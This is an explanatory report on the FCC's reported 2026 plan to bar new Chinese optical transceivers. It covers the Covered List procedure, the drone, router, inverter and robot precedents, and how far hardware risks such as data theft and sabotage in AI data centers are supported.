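# The FCC's planned import ban on new Chinese optical transceivers: legal authority, procedure and scope

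## What was reported in August 2026, and what an optical transceiver is

On 4 August 2026, Reuters reported that the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), the US regulator of telecommunications and radio, was drafting a ban on imports of new Chinese optical transceivers. An optical transceiver is a small module that turns electrical signals into light to send through a fiber-optic cable, and turns incoming light back into electrical signals. AI data centers use very large numbers of these modules to link their machines, and Chinese companies ship about two thirds of the world's supply.

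Four unnamed sources told Reuters that the draft covers only new models. Officials hoped to publish it before the end of 2026, and it would take effect on publication. Reuters warned that officials could still change or shelve it. The FCC has published no text, so what outsiders know about the planned ban comes from this story and a second one Reuters ran in November.

Shares in the two best-known Chinese makers fell the next day, according to *“禁令”传闻下的光模块巨震* (2026), a report by the Chinese business outlet 第一财经 (Yicai). Zhongji Innolight opened almost 14% down and closed 7.27% down, on turnover of 67.5 billion yuan, the heaviest in the stock's history. Eoptolink lost 5.29%. Yicai cautioned that no formal policy or official document existed yet, and that its analysis assumed a ban that might never be imposed. The White House and the FCC declined to comment. The Chinese embassy in Washington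 warned that Beijing would take all necessary measures if the United States harmed its interests. On the same day, China's commerce ministry barred people and organizations in China from dealing with Compliance Testing LLC, an American testing company that it accused of helping the FCC. According to Yicai, the ministry was objecting to the FCC's recent measures against Chinese companies in general.

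### A reported draft and a proposed rule

Some headlines made the ban sound further along than it was. One was Martindale's *FCC proposes import ban on Chinese optical transceivers* (2026), on the technology site Tom's Hardware. DIGITIMES's *US ban on Chinese optical transceiver modules* (2026) more accurately described the agency as "reportedly considering restrictions".

In American administrative law, a proposed rule is a notice that an agency normally publishes in the Federal Register, the government's daily journal, before making a rule. The notice includes the agency's legal authority and the wording or substance of the rule. The agency then takes written comments before it decides. At the FCC, the proposal also has a docket number, under which anyone can read the filings and submit their own.

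The planned ban has no published definition of a transceiver and no published test of what makes one Chinese, so lawyers cannot tell clients which equipment it would cover. An FCC notice of 27 March 2026 (docket number 26-72) dealt with whether to stop further imports of some equipment that the FCC had approved in the past. In what appears to be a summary of that notice, the law firm Pillsbury was, by contrast, able to tell its clients that the devices at risk were those that the FCC had authorized before 2022 and had classed as a security risk by 2024, and that equipment already in use was safe.

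The FCC may never publish a proposed rule. If it uses the procedure it has used for other products since December 2025, the first official text will probably also be the final one. For example, in August 2026 it received a new finding from the Department of War on power inverters, the devices that feed solar power into the grid, and its notice of 20 August put that finding into effect one day later. The plan Reuters described fits this pattern because it would take effect on publication.

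A second confusion arose in September, when several outlets reported that Chinese transceivers had avoided FCC restrictions. *China optical transceivers avoid US FCC curbs* (Lee and Cheng, 2026) covered new FCC rules on devices that contain certain components from blacklisted companies. The Korean article *중국산 광트랜시버, 美 규제서 제외* (Kwon [권], 2026), citing the South China Morning Post, reported that the final version of those rules no longer covered transceivers. *FCC靴子落地，国产光模块可以松一口气了？*, from the Chinese financial site 华尔街见闻 (Wallstreetcn), treated the rules' publication as the end of the August scare.

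The dates rule out that reading. By Wallstreetcn's own account, the FCC adopted the component rule on 22 July, almost two weeks before Reuters reported the draft on transceivers. The rule's publication in the Federal Register in September was a formality and did not decide anything about the separate transceiver measure, which officials were still writing. The full list that the FCC published on 20 August has no entry for transceivers, although Wallstreetcn states that the FCC had already brought them under its blacklist on 22 July.

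Reuters's second story, published on 11 November and carried by AsiaOne as *Microsoft presses Trump to scuttle ban on Chinese data centre tech* (2026), reported that the FCC was still working on the ban but had not addressed it publicly. The FCC did not respond to a request for comment. No FCC document on transceivers dated between then and 6 December 2026 has come to light, although nothing confirms that the agency stayed silent. A ban that takes effect on publication could come on any working day.

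The August story relies on unnamed officials, but it is reasonable to believe that a draft exists. Two sources in the November report said that a speed threshold of 3.2 terabits per second (Tbps) was under consideration, which is the kind of detail that comes up when people are working on a text. Microsoft and other companies had also taken the matter to the White House, but this is weaker evidence because they met officials some weeks after the August story and may have been reacting to it. The draft's contents are much less certain than its existence, and they may have changed since August.

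### How a transceiver works in a network

A data center has servers, which hold the processors, and switches, which pass data between servers. Both handle data as electrical signals, but all but the shortest cables between them are glass fiber, which carries light. An optical transceiver converts the electrical signals to light and back. It is usually a metal stick that plugs into a port on the front of the server or switch.

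When one server sends data to another, the sender's network card passes the data to a transceiver as electrical pulses on several parallel lanes. A signal-processing chip in the transceiver cleans up the pulses and corrects their timing, and a driver circuit uses them to vary the brightness of laser light billions of times a second. The light travels through the fiber to a second transceiver at a switch, where a detector turns it into a faint current, an amplifier strengthens the current, and another signal-processing chip recovers the bits. The switch reads the address on the data and chooses an outgoing port. A third transceiver at that port turns the data back into light for the next stretch of fiber.

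Every optical link needs two transceivers, one at each end, and data that crosses several switches is converted many times. The parts of a transceiver come from several countries. Wallstreetcn reports that the signal-processing chips come mostly from American companies such as Marvell and Broadcom, while the lasers and detectors depend on indium phosphide, a material in which China has a strong position. A module sold under a Chinese brand may therefore contain an American signal-processing chip.

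Operators would use copper cable throughout if they could, because it is cheaper and needs no conversion. A pulse travels along copper about as fast as light travels through glass, but copper weakens a rapidly changing signal over distance, and the faster the signal changes, the shorter the usable cable. At the data rates of current AI machines, a plain copper cable works for a few meters at most, enough to connect equipment within a rack or between neighboring racks. Light in a fiber travels hundreds of meters with little loss.

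### Why AI data centers need so many

Training a large AI model takes thousands of accelerators, the specialized chips that do the calculations. Each works on a part of the job, and they have to exchange results after every step before the next one can begin. If the links between them are too slow or too few, expensive chips stand idle. An ordinary web service, by contrast, can run on many servers that rarely need to exchange data. Kwon says demand for transceivers grows with the size of the data center because the operator has to join many accelerators and servers so that they work like one large system.

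A cluster of 100,000 accelerators, each with its own network connection, needs more ports than any single switch has, so engineers arrange the switches in layers. The lowest layer connects to the accelerators, the middle layer joins the lowest switches together, and the top layer joins the middle ones. If the designers want every accelerator to be able to send at full speed at the same time, the links at each level need as much total capacity as those at the level below. That requires about 100,000 links at each of the three levels, or 300,000 in total. With a transceiver at both ends of each link, the cluster needs roughly 600,000 transceivers.

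The number of transceivers varies with the design. Using copper for the shortest links would bring it down to 400,000. Some modules serve two links at once, and designers save money by giving the upper layers less capacity, which also reduces the number. But a large site may hold several such clusters, and it needs more networks for storage and outside connections. According to the Reuters story in AsiaOne, some data centers need millions of transceivers, which is plausible given this arithmetic.

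### What 800G, 1.6T and 3.2T mean

The industry sorts transceivers by how much data they carry per second in each direction. An 800G module carries 800 gigabits per second (0.8 Tbps), a 1.6T module 1.6 Tbps, and a 3.2T module 3.2 Tbps. A byte has eight bits, so an 800G module carries 100 gigabytes, or roughly the contents of twenty DVDs, each second.

Manufacturers reach these speeds by running several lanes in parallel. An 800G module usually has eight lanes of 100 gigabits per second each, and a 1.6T module has eight lanes of 200. To reach 3.2T, manufacturers must either double the speed of each lane again, to 400 gigabits, or fit sixteen 200-gigabit lanes into one module. Faster lanes require better lasers and signal processing, while additional lanes produce more heat inside a small metal case. Each increase in speed therefore requires a newly designed product, which a ban on new models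 could cover.

Faster modules give operators greater density. A 51.2 Tbps switch needs 64 modules of 800G to use its full capacity, but only 16 modules of 3.2T. Each generation needs fewer modules per unit of capacity, although the growth of AI clusters has so far kept total demand for modules rising.

Yicai names 800G and 1.6T as the high-end products that companies sell today. The 3.2T class is still to come. In an October note quoted by AsiaOne, Morgan Stanley expected 3.2T production to ramp up only in 2028 and installation to become widespread in 2029. A ban that started at 3.2T would therefore not affect what companies buy now for some time, but one that covered every new model could affect a redesigned 800G module next year.

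### Why the Covered List is the likely route

The FCC has no general power over foreign trade, but it controls equipment authorization, the approval that most electronic devices need before anyone can import or sell them in the United States. The requirement exists to prevent radio interference. It applies to virtually all products that emit radio-frequency energy, intentionally or not, according to the law firm Wiley's *Covered List Roundup* (2026). A fiber-optic module sends data as light, but its electronics switch fast enough to emit radio-frequency energy as a by-product.

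New equipment cannot get this technical approval if it is on the FCC's Covered List, which identifies communications equipment and services found to pose an unacceptable risk to US national security. According to the FCC's fact sheet of 28 July 2026, the agency can add to the list only after a finding from national security authorities. The fact sheet also says that a listing blocks new models, while models that are already authorized can stay on sale.

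No FCC document states that the agency will impose the planned ban by adding optical transceivers to its Covered List. The most direct evidence that it will is a letter of 13 August in which the Information Technology Industry Council (ITI), a trade group, asked the FCC to "refrain from adding optical transceivers" to a list. Reuters, in the AsiaOne story, calls it a trade blacklist and does not name it, but the Covered List is the FCC list that fits that description.

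Recent practice suggests the same. The *Covered List Roundup*, dated 27 October, counts four classes of foreign-made product added to the list since December 2025: drones, consumer routers, power inverters and advanced robots. On 30 September, Chairman Brendan Carr told a press conference that the Covered List process was "working exceptionally well", as Neenan (2026) reported in *Carr Defends Covered List Expansions*. Reuters's sources said in August that the ban would be limited to new models, and a listing would also have that effect without any special wording.

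Reuters described the draft as covering Chinese transceivers, but no entry on the FCC's list of 20 August bars a class of product from China alone. Each of those four product classes covers goods from every foreign country, and the entries that single out Chinese suppliers name specific companies, such as Huawei or ZTE. The FCC would have to write a new kind of entry, name the Chinese manufacturers one by one, or ban more than Reuters's sources described.

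## How a product gets onto the Covered List

The Secure and Trusted Communications Networks Act of 2019 (the Secure Networks Act), which became law in March 2020, requires a finding from national security authorities before the FCC can add to the Covered List. In the proceeding on components, a commenter asked the FCC to list a group of semiconductor makers whose products Congress had restricted in government purchasing. The FCC replied in *Protecting Against National Security Threats to the Communications Supply Chain* (2026) that it "lacks the authority to add to the Covered List on its own initiative".

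If the planned ban is a listing, then, FCC officials cannot complete it alone.

### Four sources and three risk tests

The rules for listing are in section 2 of the Act, which the U.S. Code's *Title 47* carries as section 1601. The FCC must list a piece of communications equipment "if and only if" one of four sources has determined that it poses an unacceptable risk to national security or to the safety of Americans, and the equipment is capable of at least one of three kinds of harm. The FCC calls such a finding a national security determination. The possible sources are:

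1. An interagency body of the executive branch with national security expertise. The Act gives the Federal Acquisition Security Council, which deals with risks in government purchasing, as an example.
2. The Department of Commerce, acting under Executive Order 13873, a 2019 order on the supply chain for information and communications technology.
3. Congress, through section 889(f)(3) of the defense authorization act for fiscal 2019, which covers equipment from Huawei, ZTE and three Chinese makers of cameras and radios.
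4. A national security agency: the Department of Defense (now the Department of War), the FBI, the National Security Agency, the Department of Homeland Security or the Office of the Director of National Intelligence.

The FCC read this list broadly in its rules for carrying out the Act, published in the Federal Register as *Protecting Against National Security Threats to the Communications Supply Chain* (2021). It counted sub-agencies of the five agencies, as well as two existing interagency groups: Team Telecom, which reviews foreign participation in American telecommunications, and the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States.

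One clause of Section 889 covers telecommunications or video surveillance equipment from any company that the Department of Defense reasonably believes the Chinese government owns, controls or is otherwise connected to. When the FCC wrote its rules, it knew of no company that the department had designated under this clause. Designating a company such as Zhongji Innolight would not affect transceivers from Japan or Taiwan, and in that respect it would match Reuters's description of the draft better than the recent listings do. There is no sign that officials are considering such a designation.

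Equipment qualifies if it can redirect users' traffic or expose their data, if it could allow someone to disrupt a provider's network remotely, or if it poses an unacceptable risk in some other way. CTIA, the wireless industry's trade association, wanted the FCC to confine its component rule to parts that can redirect or reveal user data. The FCC answered that meeting any one of the three tests is enough for a listing. It gave the example of an encryption chip that neither routes nor directly exposes data but contains hidden logic that lies dormant for years until someone triggers it.

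The catch-all test is very wide because it nearly repeats the finding that the agencies have already made. Equipment that doesn't meet either of the other two tests will usually meet this one because of the determination itself. On the FCC's reading, officials could list optical transceivers without showing that a module can redirect or copy the data passing through it.

### From determination to public notice

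The FCC has concluded that it cannot disregard a determination from any of the four sources, because under the Act it "shall place" the equipment on the list. Even Huawei, whose equipment was about to be listed, agreed with that reading. CTIA argued that the FCC should give less deference to bodies that work out of public view, and Huawei argued that a determination should count only if it identified particular pieces or categories of equipment. The FCC rejected both arguments, saying Congress had given it no power to tell other agencies how to reach their conclusions.

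The FCC decided in 2020 to update the Covered List without advance notice or public comment, because it believes that it must make each change whatever the public thinks of it. It left the task to its Public Safety and Homeland Security Bureau, a staff office, which issues a public notice for each update without a vote by the commissioners.

All four recent product listings used the first of the four sources, an interagency body convened by the White House. The government has not named this body, according to Wiley's *FCC Adds Foreign-Produced Power Inverters and Advanced Robotic Devices* (2026). The body sends the FCC a written determination with its reasons, its definitions and the equipment to list. In the notice, the bureau then finds that this is a "specific determination" under the Act, concludes that the FCC must act, and adds the entry. The bar on new equipment authorizations applies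 at once, and a separate ban on spending FCC subsidies on listed equipment starts 60 days later.

In the router determination, the agencies wrote that they had decided "jointly and severally", a legal phrase meaning that each agency's finding also stands by itself. A finding by one national security agency is enough for a listing, and the Act bars the FCC from removing an entry while any other valid determination supports it. The router entry could therefore survive a successful challenge to the interagency body.

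Formally, the FCC only receives the determination and publishes the result. But on 28 July 2026, one day after receiving two determinations, it issued a notice with two new entries, a fact sheet and a waiver for software updates. Staff must have prepared much of this beforehand. Reuters's report that FCC officials are drafting a transceiver ban could therefore be accurate even though the law forbids them to start one. They may be preparing a notice for a determination they expect, or helping other agencies with the determination itself.

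Lawyers who advise the affected companies dislike the procedure. The law firm Womble Bond Dickinson objected in the National Law Review that companies had no chance to be heard on drones or routers, either when the agencies made their determination or when the bureau published it. Goel, Inman and colleagues (2026), in *Tip of the Spear*, an alert from the law firm Holland & Knight, call the mechanism "brutally fast, flexible and hard to judicially unwind" and think that is why national security officials prefer it.

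The administration appears to have begun using the Covered List in place of the Commerce Department's supply-chain rules under Executive Order 13873, according to Morgan Lewis' *FCC Adds New Foreign-Made Consumer Routers, Signaling the Administration's Shifting ICTS Approach* (2026). Speed may be part of the reason. The FCC wrote in 2020 that Commerce planned to make a preliminary determination and allow a notice period before the final one. An interagency body acting under the Secure Networks Act can skip both steps.

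### The four precedents

| Product | FCC received determination | FCC listed product | What the original listing covered | Main reasons the agencies gave |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drones | 21 December 2025 | 22 December 2025 | Uncrewed aircraft, the equipment that controls them, and critical components | Surveillance, theft of data, attacks on crowds and infrastructure, reliance on foreign factories |
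| Consumer routers | 20 March 2026 | 23 March 2026 | Networking devices mainly for homes that customers can install themselves | Cyberattacks through routers, reliance on foreign factories |
| Power inverters | 27 July 2026 | 28 July 2026 | Inverters with parts for remote communication, control or monitoring | Remote shutdown, data collection, lack of a secure US supply |
| Advanced robots | 27 July 2026 | 28 July 2026 | Mobile robots, such as humanoids and quadrupeds | Surveillance, remote takeover, reliance on foreign supply |

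The first of these began with a much narrower request from Congress. In December 2024, Congress gave the security agencies one year to decide whether equipment from two Chinese drone makers, DJI and Autel, posed an unacceptable risk. If they missed the deadline, the FCC had to list the equipment anyway. The agencies finished two days early. Their determination, attached to the FCC's *Public Safety and Homeland Security Bureau Announces Addition of Uncrewed Aircraft Systems* (2025), covered the two companies and drones from every foreign country.

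The agencies gave both security and industrial policy reasons. They warned that foreign manufacturers could collect images and location data over U.S. territory or disable drones through software updates, and they pointed to the coming World Cup and Olympics. They also argued that the country needs its own drone industry in wartime, and that to build one "we must cease the importation of all new foreign-manufactured" drones and critical components. Steptoe's *FCC Adds Drones to the Covered List* notes that the drone entry is the only one of the four that explicitly includes components. These include flight controllers, cameras, batteries and motors, and the definition is open-ended. If officials took the same approach to transceivers, a module assembled in the United States with Chinese lasers might not qualify for approval.

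In their determination on routers, included in a March notice from the FCC (2026), the agencies linked foreign-made routers to Volt Typhoon, Flax Typhoon and Salt Typhoon, three hacking campaigns that had already attacked American communications, energy, transport and water systems. They found two unacceptable risks: a supply chain weakness that could disrupt the economy and national defense, and a cybersecurity risk to critical infrastructure and to Americans directly.

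The scope of a Covered List entry can depend on definitions outside the entry itself. The router entry reads "routers produced in a foreign country", but it covers only consumer devices because a footnote to the list adopts the definitions in the determination. This excludes the large machines that telephone companies and data centers use, which the entry's wording would seem to include. A speed threshold for transceivers, such as the 3.2 Tbps that Reuters's sources mentioned, could likewise appear in a determination's definitions and not in the entry.

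The agencies cited the same two risks for inverters and robots, according to a July notice from the FCC (2026). They said foreign firms could switch off inverters connected to the American grid or use them to gather data, and hostile actors could spy through robots or take control of them. Each determination also found a supply-chain vulnerability that could disrupt economic security. According to *United States*, a summary from the Chinese state research institute CAICT, the definition of advanced robots includes autonomous mobile robots that can navigate on land and avoid obstacles.

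None of the four closely resembles a transceiver. Consumers buy routers and many drones, while most high-speed transceivers go to data center operators, which buy in bulk and often have technical staff who can test them. Inverters are more similar because they are industrial equipment that other businesses install. But the agencies' case against inverters depended on the devices' remote connections, and the first definition covered only models that had them.

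### From named companies to places of production

Before December 2025, entries on the Covered List identified companies. The first version, published in March 2021, listed Huawei, ZTE, Hytera, Hikvision and Dahua. The FCC later added the Russian software company Kaspersky and several Chinese telephone carriers. Such an entry, which this report calls producer-based, applies to the company and its subsidiaries and affiliates wherever they build their products.

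The Covered List gained no new entry between July 2024 and December 2025. The FCC must tell the public whenever twelve months pass without an update, as it noted in a 2025 notice, and this gap was long enough to trigger that requirement.

The drone listing was the first to define a class of equipment by where it is made, which makes it a location-based entry. Under this kind of entry the nationality of the company does not matter. The American companies Netgear and Amazon both needed exemptions for routers that they produce abroad. A Chinese company that did all its design and manufacturing in the United States would, in principle, need none, unless the list also named it. (What counts as foreign production is a hard question in its own right, because the agencies include design and development as well as assembly.)

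In *The FCC Covered List*, an analysis for the Center for Strategic and International Studies, Badgi (2026) describes the change as an expansion from specific high-risk suppliers to entire categories of foreign technology. With category entries, officials do not have to make a case against each manufacturer, and a company cannot escape the restrictions by selling through a new brand. However, these entries also restrict suppliers in allied countries whom nobody has accused of wrongdoing. Morrison Foerster's *Foreign-Produced Technology in the Crosshairs* notes that the restrictions are still widely understood to target production in China.

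The Act also supports location-based entries less clearly. It refers to equipment "produced or provided by any entity", and opponents can argue that Congress meant identified companies.

The FCC still uses the older method of naming individual companies. On 7 July 2026 it listed the international telephone services of one company, Digitalsystem Technology. The drone listing combined both methods, covering all foreign-made drones and, separately, the communications and video equipment of DJI, Autel and their partners. A transceiver determination could also name the leading Chinese manufacturers alongside a broader class of product. Naming them would have further consequences, because several FCC rules, including the July 2026 rule on components, apply only to companies the list identifies.

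### Corrections after publication

Nobody outside the government sees an entry before it takes effect, so mistakes are found afterwards. The FCC first corrected the drone entry after 16 days. On 7 January 2026 the Department of War sent the FCC a new determination, which the bureau published the same day in the FCC's *Public Safety and Homeland Security Bureau Announces Exemption of Certain Uncrewed Aircraft* (2026). The determination exempted drones and components that are on the Blue UAS list, a Pentagon register of models that have passed security tests, and those that meet the Buy American standard, which requires manufacture in the United States and domestic parts worth more than 65% of the total cost of components.

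The department had already tested the Blue UAS products and judged them secure, but the December listing still barred new foreign-made models among them. In January the department made the exemption for Blue UAS products temporary, reasoning that reliance on any foreign country for critical parts still weakens the American drone industry. Both exemptions were to end on 1 January 2027, but the FCC has since extended them by a year and added one for toy drones.

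Security updates were another problem. Under rules the FCC adopted in October 2025, a software change could have made an already approved drone prohibited equipment. The FCC's engineering office waived that rule on 21 January, a month after drones were listed. For routers, inverters and robots, it issued the waiver on the day of the listing. Even so, the FCC revised its published answers to common questions eight days after the router listing, as Mondaq reported, and from May it allowed AT&T and others to change some hardware in approved routers because certain parts had become scarce.

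The FCC narrowed the inverter entry on 20 August, 23 days after adding it, by adopting a new definition from the Department of War. The entry now covers only inverters that work in parallel with the public grid, because the department concluded that a fault in an off-grid inverter has local effects and does not threaten the wider power system. Inverters that qualify for a federal manufacturing tax credit or meet the Buy American standard are exempt.

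The same document also made the entry stricter. The July definition had mentioned Wi-Fi, cellular, Bluetooth "or other similar connection", so manufacturers could reasonably have thought that it excluded inverters with only a wired link. The department wrote that the definition also covers inverters with wired links such as Ethernet, and those that merely have a place to fit a communications part. Companies hoping for a quick correction to a transceiver entry could find it made stricter instead, because one department can revise the definition in either direction on its own authority, and the new version can bind them the next day.

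The FCC must take equipment off the list entirely if the body that made the determination reverses it and no other determination supports the entry. The FCC cannot do so merely because it now thinks the determination was wrong.

### Conditional Approval

A manufacturer that cannot get the definition changed can ask for an exemption for its own product, which the FCC calls a Conditional Approval. The Department of War or the Department of Homeland Security decides on applications, but only the Department of War can decide on those for robots. The FCC then announces the result and exempts the product from the list. In an FCC notice of 22 April 2026, for example, the bureau reported that the Department of War had approved certain routers from Amazon and its subsidiary eero. Netgear and Adtran had received approvals on 14 April, about three weeks after the router listing.

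The application is demanding. The guidance that the FCC published with the router determination asks for:

- the company's ownership, including everyone who holds 5% or more, and the nationality of its directors and executives;
- any foreign government ownership, influence or financing;
- a full bill of materials, with the country of origin of every component and of the software;
- the reasons the company does not already make the router in the United States;
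- a detailed plan, with dates, for starting or expanding American production, and the investment committed to it over the next one to five years.

An approval lasts up to 18 months, and the company has to report on its production plan every quarter. If it applies for an extension, it must show its progress. A knowing breach of the terms ends the approval and bars the company from applying again. The guidance provides for no appeal, and decisions are final unless the departments choose to change them.

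These terms make Conditional Approval more than a security check, because they also serve the determinations' other aim of ending American dependence on foreign factories. A plan to build a factory in Texas serves that aim, but it does not make the router that a company ships from Taiwan this year any safer. The early approvals suggest that the process can work quickly for American brands. They reveal little about how a large Chinese manufacturer would fare, since it would have to disclose its links to the Chinese state and promise to move production to the United States.

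How well the exemption process would work for transceivers would depend on how officials write the entry. If it covered all foreign production, American and Japanese suppliers with factories in Asia would need many approvals, and data center operators would depend on how fast two departments could process them. If it covered only Chinese products, fewer companies would have to apply, and the departments might offer no exemptions, since the Secure Networks Act does not entitle manufacturers to them.

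### The documents to expect

If the government lists transceivers in the way it listed the four earlier product classes, the papers should come in roughly this order:

1. **A national security determination**, which the interagency body or a single agency sends to the FCC. It would define "optical transceiver" and state the risks. The public would probably not see it until the FCC published it.
2. **A public notice from the Public Safety and Homeland Security Bureau**, between the same day and three days later. Its number would begin with "DA", for delegated authority, which marks a staff decision; documents that the commissioners adopt have numbers beginning with "FCC". The determination and the updated Covered List would be attached. The recent notices all carry the docket numbers 18-89, 21-232 and 21-233.
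3. **A fact sheet or press release, answers to common questions, and instructions for Conditional Approval**, on the same day or soon after.
4. **A waiver from the Office of Engineering and Technology**, which would let manufacturers keep updating the software of transceivers that the FCC had already approved.
5. **Further determinations and notices** over the following weeks and months, with exemptions, a revised definition or the first Conditional Approvals.

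The steps for adding a product to the Covered List do not include a notice of proposed rulemaking. The FCC does issue proposals when it wants to restrict products it has already approved, such as the "military-grade" drones in a notice that Pillsbury mentions, but Reuters's sources described a ban only on new models.

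## The national-security reasons, and how well they are supported

Reuters's sources said officials want to stop Chinese companies from stealing data, installing malware or disrupting service at American data centers. The government has not published the reasoning behind these fears, so any assessment of them has to start from how transceivers work and what outsiders have told the FCC about similar parts.

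Data theft fits the Secure Networks Act's test for equipment that can redirect traffic or expose users' data. Disruption fits imperfectly under the test for equipment that could let someone disrupt a network remotely, because Congress wrote that test for communications providers' networks, and the private network inside an AI data center may not count as one. The Act has no separate test for malware, since malware is a means to the other two harms, but officials could place it under the catch-all test, which is broad enough to cover all three.

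### The parts that matter

All the traffic on a link passes through the module's signal-processing chip, so that chip is the best place in the module to spy on the traffic. But an ordinary chip of this kind does not need to recognize addresses or files in the stream, and it holds each piece of data for only a tiny fraction of a second.

A second, much smaller chip, the microcontroller, runs the module. The networking blogger benjojo describes most simple modules as "very basic inside", with laser drivers, plus a memory chip and a microcontroller that identify the module to the switch. In the faster modules that AI clusters use, the microcontroller also adjusts the lasers, monitors the temperature and starts up the signal processor.

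Both chips run firmware, which is software stored in the device that manufacturers can often change after delivery to fix faults. The sponsors of a Senate bill against Chinese transceivers in sensitive government systems treat this as the main danger. In their news release, as reported in the Williamsport Sun-Gazette's *McCormick, Fetterman cosponsor bill to prevent Chinese-made optical transceivers from being used* (2026), they warn that reprogrammable firmware can create security risks in such networks. A module has no internet connection of its own, so the manufacturer normally cannot update it directly, and the operator installs the update through the switch. But the manufacturer writes the update file, and few customers can check all of it.

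The switch communicates with the microcontroller over a management link, a pair of wires separate from the lanes that carry traffic. It uses the link to read the module's identity, temperature and light levels, and to change settings. The link typically carries at most about a million bits per second, compared with the 800 billion bits of traffic per second that an 800G module carries.

The signal processor is usually American even in a Chinese module, so a Chinese manufacturer that wanted to read traffic would have to tamper with that chip or its firmware, replace it, or hide another chip beside it. Tampering with the microcontroller would be much easier, because the manufacturer usually writes that firmware.

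Some modules contain far more than these basic parts. benjojo (2022) ran Linux and standard routing software on a specialized module with 512 megabytes of memory, and suggested using it as a small server for jobs that cheap switches cannot do. The module used a smaller and much slower format than AI clusters do, and its maker openly sold it as a computer, but it shows that a whole computer can fit inside a housing that looks like any other module. Some researchers also want ordinary modules to do more computing, such as filtering or tagging traffic, which would give attackers more to misuse in future modules.

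### What a compromised module could do

Stealing data is harder than the module's position in the network suggests. If an attacker controlled the signal processor of an 800G module, the processor would handle up to 100 gigabytes of data every second but have almost nowhere to store it. It would have to pick out something small and valuable, such as a password, and then send it out of the building.

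A compromised transceiver could send data out through its management link, but that link ends at the switch, where software would have to pass the data on. The link is also so slow that copying one terabyte of AI model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, would take about three months. The transceiver could instead insert extra packets into the traffic, addressed to an outside machine. The operator's firewalls might block or record these packets, and the networks that connect accelerators often have no direct route to the internet.

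Encryption makes theft harder still. Cignal AI (2026), a market research firm that covers the optical industry, notes that the largest cloud companies in many cases specify MACsec, a standard that encrypts data between two neighboring devices. If the switch or network card does the encrypting, the module receives only scrambled data. MACsec also attaches a code to each packet to prove that the packet came from the other device, so the receiver would discard packets that a module had altered or forged.

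Even with MACsec, a module could record hardware addresses and the size and timing of packets, which might reveal when a company starts a large training run. Encryption protects only the links where an operator has turned it on, and it does not protect against the module if the module itself does the encrypting. Cignal's phrase "many cases" is consistent with a good deal of traffic being unencrypted.

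Malware would have to spread from the module to the switch. When someone plugs in a module, the switch reads its identity data. If the switch's code for handling this data had a bug, a malicious module could send a malformed reply and possibly run its own instructions on the switch, much as a rigged USB stick can attack a laptop. An attacker who controlled the switch could redirect traffic and reach other machines. But the attack depends on a flaw in the switch maker's software, and the maker could fix that flaw once it was known.

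A module's firmware can disrupt service by turning off the laser, corrupting the signal or reporting a false temperature. Encryption doesn't prevent this because it protects the content of the traffic, not the light that carries it. According to the Foundation for American Innovation's *China's Hidden Point of Leverage* (2026), a single cluster built with Nvidia's GB200 chips needs nearly 18,500 transceivers. Since the accelerators have to wait for one another, a few failed links can hold up a whole job. Intermittent faults would be worse than a complete failure, since engineers might spend days blaming cables or software.

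The attacker would still need a way to start the sabotage. A timer in the firmware would need no outside contact, but the attacker would have to choose the date in advance. A secret pattern in the traffic could trigger the sabotage if the signal processor had been altered to recognize it. A harmful update would work only if operators installed it. None of these is impossible for a government with access to the factory, and the damage could be widespread if many modules ran the same firmware. Operators could remove each bad module in seconds, but they would need thousands of replacements, perhaps from the same suppliers.

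Of the three harms that Reuters's sources named, disruption is the most technically plausible. Supporters of the Senate bill say that Beijing could use the devices to disrupt access to American AI tools and the cloud, according to Alper's *US lawmakers aim to keep China's datacenter tech out of sensitive government systems* (2026).

### The case made to the FCC

The most detailed public arguments come from the FCC's proceeding on components, which led to its July 2026 order (FCC 26-50). David Feith and Michael Sobolik of the Hudson Institute, a Washington think tank, named optical transceivers among the parts that an adversary could exploit, along with semiconductors, circuit boards and the modules that connect everyday devices to the internet. As the FCC recounts in paragraphs 22 to 26 of the order, they argued that such parts are hidden inside larger systems, so users do not know who made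 them. They said the risks were "particularly pronounced with data centers".

Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, also named transceivers. He told the FCC that such parts run their own firmware beneath the operating system, where a compromise is more powerful, lasts longer and is harder to find than one in an application. He added that one actor anywhere in a chip's design or manufacturing can introduce the defect, even if another company assembles the finished device. He considers a Huawei chip inside another company's product as risky as a Huawei product.

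The FCC largely agreed. It reasoned that a hostile chipmaker could build in hidden functions that intercept, record, alter or reroute information, or help with sabotage. Antivirus programs and firewalls generally cannot detect malicious circuits in a chip, and a manufacturer cannot fix them with a software update. The FCC also wrote that encryption may be "substantially undermined" if a chip that other security features depend on is compromised.

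This reasoning applies to transceivers only in part. The FCC wrote that the danger depends on a component's "function, privileges, and integration into the device". A switch's main processor can read the switch's memory and may hold its encryption keys. A transceiver sits in an outside port, usually has no direct access to that memory, and never handles the keys if the encryption happens in the switch. McGuire's warning that a compromised chip can take over its host device therefore applies much more strongly to a processor than to an optical module.

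The research the FCC cites is about hardware other than optical transceivers. In a 2016 paper, academics hid a tiny malicious circuit in a working processor. In 2018, the security company ESET discovered malware in the startup firmware of personal computers. In 2023, Google's security researchers found flaws in Samsung phone modems that attackers could exploit over the internet. These cases show that attacks below the operating system are real, but the modem flaws were apparently mistakes rather than sabotage, and the malware ESET found was not installed at the factory.

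These comments also do not make the full case for the planned ban. Feith, Sobolik and McGuire were supporting a rule about parts from companies on the Covered List, whose equipment the government had already found too risky, so they did not have to show that an unlisted company such as Zhongji Innolight belongs on the list. A determination on transceivers would have to justify restricting unlisted companies, either by giving reasons to distrust particular manufacturers or by arguing that foreign production is itself a risk.

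The House Select Committee on China offers a reason of the first kind, based on who makes the device. After Reuters's August story, it posted that a company on the Pentagon's list of Chinese military companies "should not be wiring America's data centers", as AsiaOne reported, and it urged the FCC to go ahead. The argument has some force, because Chinese law obliges companies to assist state intelligence work and an American customer has no practical way to find out whether a supplier has been told to do so, but it does not establish that a module can do what the committee fears.

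The Foundation for Defense of Democracies (2026), a think tank that favors tougher restrictions on China, went further in written testimony for a House Judiciary subcommittee in January. It grouped transceivers with lidar, the laser sensors that cars use to map their surroundings, as components that "collect data" and "are vulnerable to attack". The comparison is loose, because an ordinary transceiver passes data along and records only its own condition, not its surroundings.

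### Looking for an actual attack

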